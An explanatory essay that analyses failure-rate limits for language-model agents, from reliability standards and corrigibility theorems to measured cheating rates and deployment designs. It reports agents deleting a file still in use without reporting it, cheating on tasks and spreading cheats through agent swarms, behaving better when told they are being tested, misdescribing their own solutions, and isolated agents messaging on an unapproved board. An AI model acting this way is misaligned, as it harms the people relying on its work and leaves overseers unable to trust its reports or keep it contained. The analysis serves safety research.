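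| Limit | Failures per hour | Time until one system reaches 5% | Time until 10,000 systems reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one catastrophic condition | 0.000000001 | 5,850 years | 7 months |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 0.00000001 | 585 years | 3 weeks |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 0.0000001 | 59 years | 2 days |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 0.000001 | 5.9 years | 5 hours |
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 0.00001 | 7 months | 31 minutes |

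The last two columns assume a constant rate and continuous operation, and the final column gives the probability of at least one failure anywhere. At one step a minute, the work-or-park agent's hazard is 0.006 per hour, which is 600 times the limit for the lowest level.

Nobody can demonstrate the strictest of these rates by testing alone. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite the long-standing finding that such demonstrations are often infeasible for software. For hardware, engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts and rely on redundancy. Aviation practice prescribes how carefully to develop and check software, but does not assign it a probability of failure.

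A limit on the failure rate bounds the total risk only if the system has a finite lifetime. An aircraft that retires after 100,000 flight hours has about a one in 10,000 chance of suffering a particular catastrophic failure, and about a 1% chance of suffering any catastrophic failure at all. If an agent ran indefinitely at the same total failure rate, its cumulative risk would pass 5% after 59 years and 50% after about 790.

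## What do these results imply for language-model agents?

Limits per flight hour work because engineers agree on what counts as a flight, a failure and a retirement. Someone has to define the equivalent terms for a language-model agent before any of the theorems apply to it.

### From the model to a deployed agent

Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, uses a test that closely resembles the disk-cleaning example. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent in this test had to free up space in a shared cache of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

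| Part of the model | In a deployed agent | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Files, backups, permissions, other people's plans | Too large to list, and the rules that govern it change |
| Observation | Text from commands, documents and people | An attacker may have written it |
| History | The context | The software may cut or summarise old text |
| Policy | The model, its instructions and the software around it | Companies update all three |
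| Step | A token, a command or a whole task | The choice changes every per-step figure |
| Violation | For example, destroying an only copy | People may disagree, or never notice |
| Run | Everything that happens while the data matter | Most sessions end much sooner |

The definition of a step matters most for discounted limits. At γ = 0.99, a discounted limit of 1% stops constraining the agent after about 458 steps. If a step is a token and a command takes 200 tokens, 458 steps is little more than two commands.

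The end of a run must also be defined carefully. Files deleted in an hour-long session stay deleted after it ends, so a limit on data loss should cover the whole period in which the data matter, and every agent that works on the server during that period. Treating each session as a new run has the same effect as giving the agent a new risk budget for every plan.

A violation can be hard to define. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Zero out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, but even that would be a large drop from 20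 out of 20. In POMDP terms, what the user meant is part of the hidden state, and the agent can ask about it just as it can search for a backup.

Attackers are a more serious problem for the POMDP model, which has fixed observation probabilities. An attacker chooses what the agent reads and can try something else after each failure. In a public contest in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded per-attempt success rates from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. Even at a constant 0.3%, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 231 attempts. Every-run limits work better against attackers because they already assume the worst possible observation at each step.

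Copies of one model don't fail independently, because they share any flaw in its training. A limit on each copy's risk therefore doesn't determine how many will fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 5% lifetime risk of destroying its database. If the copies fail independently, the company should expect to lose about 50 databases. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all 1,000.

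Copies can also make each other behave worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. *Reward hacking* here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

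Tests on single agents can therefore understate the hazard of a group. Isolating the agents would help, but the isolation may not last. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

### Which limit does training enforce?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the language model is trained to raise that score. Nayebi (2025) objects in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that this merges all norms into a single learned score. Safety then acts as a penalty within the score, so a sufficiently helpful answer can outweigh the harm in it, and nothing bounds how often that happens.

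Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains separate models of helpfulness and harm and limits the expected cost of a response. Its cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose the model assigns −1 to each harmless answer and 10 to each harmful one. If 8% of answers are harmful, the average cost is −0.12, which meets a limit of zero.

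*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee. The algorithm first chooses a candidate model, then calculates an upper confidence bound on its mean cost. The candidate passes only if that bound is within the limit. The probability of passing a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ, if the test's assumptions hold and users' prompts resemble the training prompts.

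Like the ζ of Liu and colleagues, the δ in this theorem is the chance of misleading data, not the chance of a harmful answer. With 10,000 test answers and a δ of 5%, the model that gives harmful answers 8% of the time would pass about 99% of the time. Passing is the correct result, because the model's mean cost is within the limit, but it would still give about 80 harmful answers in every 1,000.

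*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents a stricter method. It extends Sauté RL by adding the remaining budget to the state while the model writes its answer. Without retraining the model, a learned critic evaluates partial answers and steers the model away from those that would exceed the budget. In theory, every response stays within the budget with probability one.

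| Method | Form of limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | A penalty in the score | No bound |
| Safe RLHF | Expected cost | The average response |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* | Expected cost, with confidence 1 − δ | The average response |
| *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* | Every-run limit | Each response |

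Only the last of these limits holds for any number of responses without weakening, because a sum of zeros is zero. But the costs come from a learned model. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the cost model doesn't detect the harm, the risk can build up as it does for the work-or-park agent.

A limit on each response can also miss harm that takes several responses to complete. An agent that deletes a backup in one response and the original in another destroys the data, though either deletion alone would do no lasting damage. To prevent this, the cost model has to account for what earlier commands did to the server, and the budget has to carry over from one response to the next. None of the methods in the table limits the risk over a whole task or over the lifetime of a deployment.

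### A bound over many steps

Nayebi's paper addresses many steps and hidden state. Its subject is *corrigibility*, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In each round, the agent can act, wait for a human to approve an action, or switch itself off.

The agent has five separate utilities, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights $\alpha_1>\dots>\alpha_5$ are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for a failure on a higher priority. If the agent has learned the utilities perfectly and plans perfectly, it never fails in any of the ways the theorem covers.

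Real agents do neither. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned utility of a single round, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. Over $T$ rounds, the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

$$\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,C_\Delta\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t},$$

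where $C_\Delta$ is smaller when the gaps between priorities are larger. The sum at the end grows very quickly. The table shows its value for γ = 0.99, and how small the product of the other two factors has to be for a bound of 5%.

| Rounds | Horizon factor | Largest product of the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 171 | 0.0003 |
| 500 | 15,000 | 0.000003 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 0.00000002 |

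Discounting is again the cause: late rounds hardly affect the discounted total, so a plan that is very nearly optimal at the start can still go badly wrong later. For any positive error, the bound exceeds 100% once $T$ is large enough.

The theorem also requires each gap to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a round's total utility. This is impossible at γ = 0.99, where the threshold is $198B_{\max}$, because no gap can be larger than $2B_{\max}$. Nayebi states in the appendix that a suitable choice of weights can meet the condition for γ below 1/3 at best. The order of the weights seems to narrow this range further, to γ below 1/9, because the gap that protects against irreversible effects is at most $\alpha_4$ while $B_{\max}$ exceeds $4\alpha_4$. At γ = 1/9, a reward two rounds ahead counts for about 1%. For larger γ, Nayebi proposes clipping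 the rewards but doesn't derive a bound for that case. The figures in the table therefore show how the formula grows with the horizon, but they aren't a guarantee for an agent with γ = 0.99.

A companion result bounds the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi measures from 0 to 1. On runs without any of the failures above, the probability that this loss exceeds λ within $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For λ close to 1 and 100 rounds, the bound is 99.5%, which rules out almost nothing.

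The design also relies heavily on human judgment, because the agent waits for approval before every action. If a colleague wrongly approves a deletion, the data are lost even though the agent has met the theorem's standard.

### What an auditor can decide

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has a positive probability of ever misbehaving. For any computer program, we can build an agent that simulates the program and misbehaves if and only if the program halts. A general test for misbehaviour would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

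Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a good enough plan exists. Nayebi's theorem instead concerns an auditor who already has the agent and only wants to know what it will do. The theorem requires agents with unlimited memory. A language model with a fixed context on a server with finite storage has finitely many configurations, so the answer to the auditor's question is computable in principle. But a context of a million tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, has $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents, too many to check one by one. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents, and designers can build an agent, or the software around it, so that a certificate is easy to find.

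Nayebi avoids this problem by checking only a fixed number of steps $H$. According to the paper, an auditor can efficiently decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within $H$ steps is zero, while keeping the model's weights and users' logs private. The procedure in the proof simulates the agent many times, adds random noise for privacy, and passes the agent if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter.

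That procedure can't show that an agent's probability of misbehaviour is zero. With enough simulations, an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would nearly always pass. An efficient exact test probably doesn't exist, even for short horizons. An agent could guess a random solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its probability of misbehaviour would be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so an efficient exact test would solve an NP-hard problem.

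Auditors can still use tests with a fixed horizon to support a weaker claim. By the $3/n$ rule, about 300 independent runs with no misbehaviour are enough to exclude a misbehaviour rate above 1% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to runs of the tested length, on tasks like the tested ones.

### What measured rates can support

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Four of the rates below come from Gray Swan's page, and the one for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Faisal. If runs were independent and each had the listed chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheating run would pass 5% and 50% after the numbers of runs shown.

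| Model | Cheating rate | Runs to pass 5% | Runs to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7 | 87 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 5 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1 | 4 |

The rates are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the chance of at least one case would pass 50% after 9 to 58 runs.

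An average over scenarios also doesn't show how the cases are distributed. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that scenario would be more likely than not to see the model cheat within four runs, while another company might never see it.

The true rate in deployment could be lower than in these tests, because testers choose scenarios that offer a way to cheat and many real tasks don't. It could also be higher, because some models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when an extra line said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57%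 to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment chosen because the effect was likely to show there. But if a model can recognise a test without being told, testers can't assume that a low rate will carry over to real work.

Some cheating also escapes notice. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search records of agents' work for cheating. It warns that the search may have missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. The post on Fable 5.2 reports runs in which the grader's verdict of cheating looked mistaken until closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solution.

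Cheating on a test is also much less serious than destroying a database, and nobody has shown a fixed ratio between the rates of the two, so a cheating rate of 0.8% per run doesn't imply a 0.8% risk of catastrophe. But even the best model in the table still cheats at a rate well above zero, although its developer presumably tried to remove this behaviour. Showing that some rarer and worse behaviour has a rate of exactly zero would need a different kind of evidence.

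### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard explained how success rates fall with task length in a set of research-engineering tasks. Task length here is the time a human would need, not the time the agent takes. Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so at twice its half-life an agent succeeds 25% of the time.

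Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026. The new evidence comes from fitting a Weibull distribution, under which the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$\Pr(\text{success})=e^{-(\lambda t)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant when $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k<1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard than older ones at every point of a task, but nearly the same $k$.

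The difference is largest at the high success rates that safety requires. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human eight hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 95% | 36 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 27 hours | 59 hours |

The data don't determine which curve to use. The log-logistic, another common curve, fits slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

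None of these curves would satisfy a lifetime limit. With $k=0.6$, the hazard falls in proportion to $t^{-0.4}$, but a power-law hazard has a finite sum only if it falls faster than $1/t$. Under the log-logistic curve, the hazard eventually falls like $1/t$, which is still too slow, so an agent that followed either curve forever would be certain to fail.

These results concern task failures, most of which do no lasting harm. The falling hazard also has at least two possible explanations. An agent may make fewer mistakes once it is familiar with a task. Alternatively, some tasks may be easier for the agent than others, so the ones it is still getting right after an hour are mostly the easy ones. In the second case, the hazard falls for the same reason as it did for the agent of unknown type, without any change in the agent.

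### Ways to set the limit

One option is to deploy the agent for a fixed term, such as a month, and renew the term only after a review. A real system can meet a high-probability safety limit over a month, and testers can collect evidence on whether it does. The end of a term is also a natural time to change the model, since an old version's record provides little evidence about a new one.

The main objection is that the terms' risks add up, as they do when an agent gets a new budget for every plan. A company could halve the budget each term, so that the first term gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and the total never exceeds 5%. But the tenth term would have a budget of about 0.005%. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 61,000 terms without a failure, compared with 120 for the first term's budget.

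Renewal could even raise the risk if each term starts with a fresh agent. *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when the hazard falls during a task, every fresh agent starts again at the high early rate. With $k=0.6$ and a 50% chance that one agent completes an eight-hour task, eight agents that each did one hour of it would all succeed only 20% of the time. If the hazard falls because the agent gets to know the task, the company should renew the same agent, or at least pass on what it has learned to the next one. If the hazard falls only because the tasks that survive are the easy ones, a replacement takes over an easy task and adds little risk.

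Many copies working for the same company can share one risk budget. This keeps the probability that any of them fails within the limit, however their failures are correlated, because Boole's inequality doesn't assume independence. But it restricts them severely. A thousand copies of the work-or-park agent would have to share its 500 working steps, so at most half of them could take even one step. If the copies tend to fail together, a shared budget is stricter than the limit requires, because it counts overlapping risks more than once. A company might still want one, since a shared failure would destroy many databases at once.

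A shared budget also needs a reliable record of what every copy has done and the right amount to deduct for each step. Vaid's results suggest that this amount can't be the same for every agent, because an agent with a cheating neighbour was 22 times as likely to cheat as one without.

A lifetime limit requires a safe state that the agent can retire to, as the invariant-set theorem shows for finite models. For the disk-cleaning agent, that state could be read-only access enforced by the server. The agent would still be useful if it could find large folders and recommend deletions to a colleague. Keeping it in that state is difficult, because an administrator may restore its permissions or the agent may find a way around the restrictions, as the supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026. Some agents have no safe state because people depend on them to keep working.

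For irreversible acts, an every-run limit is the most robust choice. It doesn't weaken with time or with the number of copies of the agent, and it holds against an attacker who controls what the agent reads. For example, the storage system could refuse to delete a file permanently until it has checked that another copy of the file exists. Safety then depends on a simple program that engineers can verify, whatever the language model does.

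The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to list the irreversible acts and may miss some. A rule against deleting files doesn't stop an agent from overwriting a file, encrypting it and losing the key, or emailing it to a stranger. A strict rule may also block most useful work. Human approval makes the rule more flexible, but brings back the risk that somebody approves the wrong command.

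Making irreversible acts recoverable often makes more sense. Suppose every deleted file stays in a recycling folder for 30 days, and people notice and reverse 99% of wrong deletions in that time. The work-or-park agent still makes wrong deletions as often as before, but its hazard of permanent loss falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 per step, and the work it can do within a 5% budget rises from 500 steps to 50,000.

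A limit on the rate of harm is enough when people can repair the harm, and it lets the agent keep working. The permitted rate should depend on how much people can repair. If 1,000 copies each do ten tasks a day and cheat on 0.8% of them, somebody has to find and correct about 80 cases a day.

Correcting a case also may not undo all its effects. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. If other agents can still read the rejected work, they may copy the cheat even after the company has corrected the result. The company would also have to remove the cheat from the shared record, ideally before another agent reads it.
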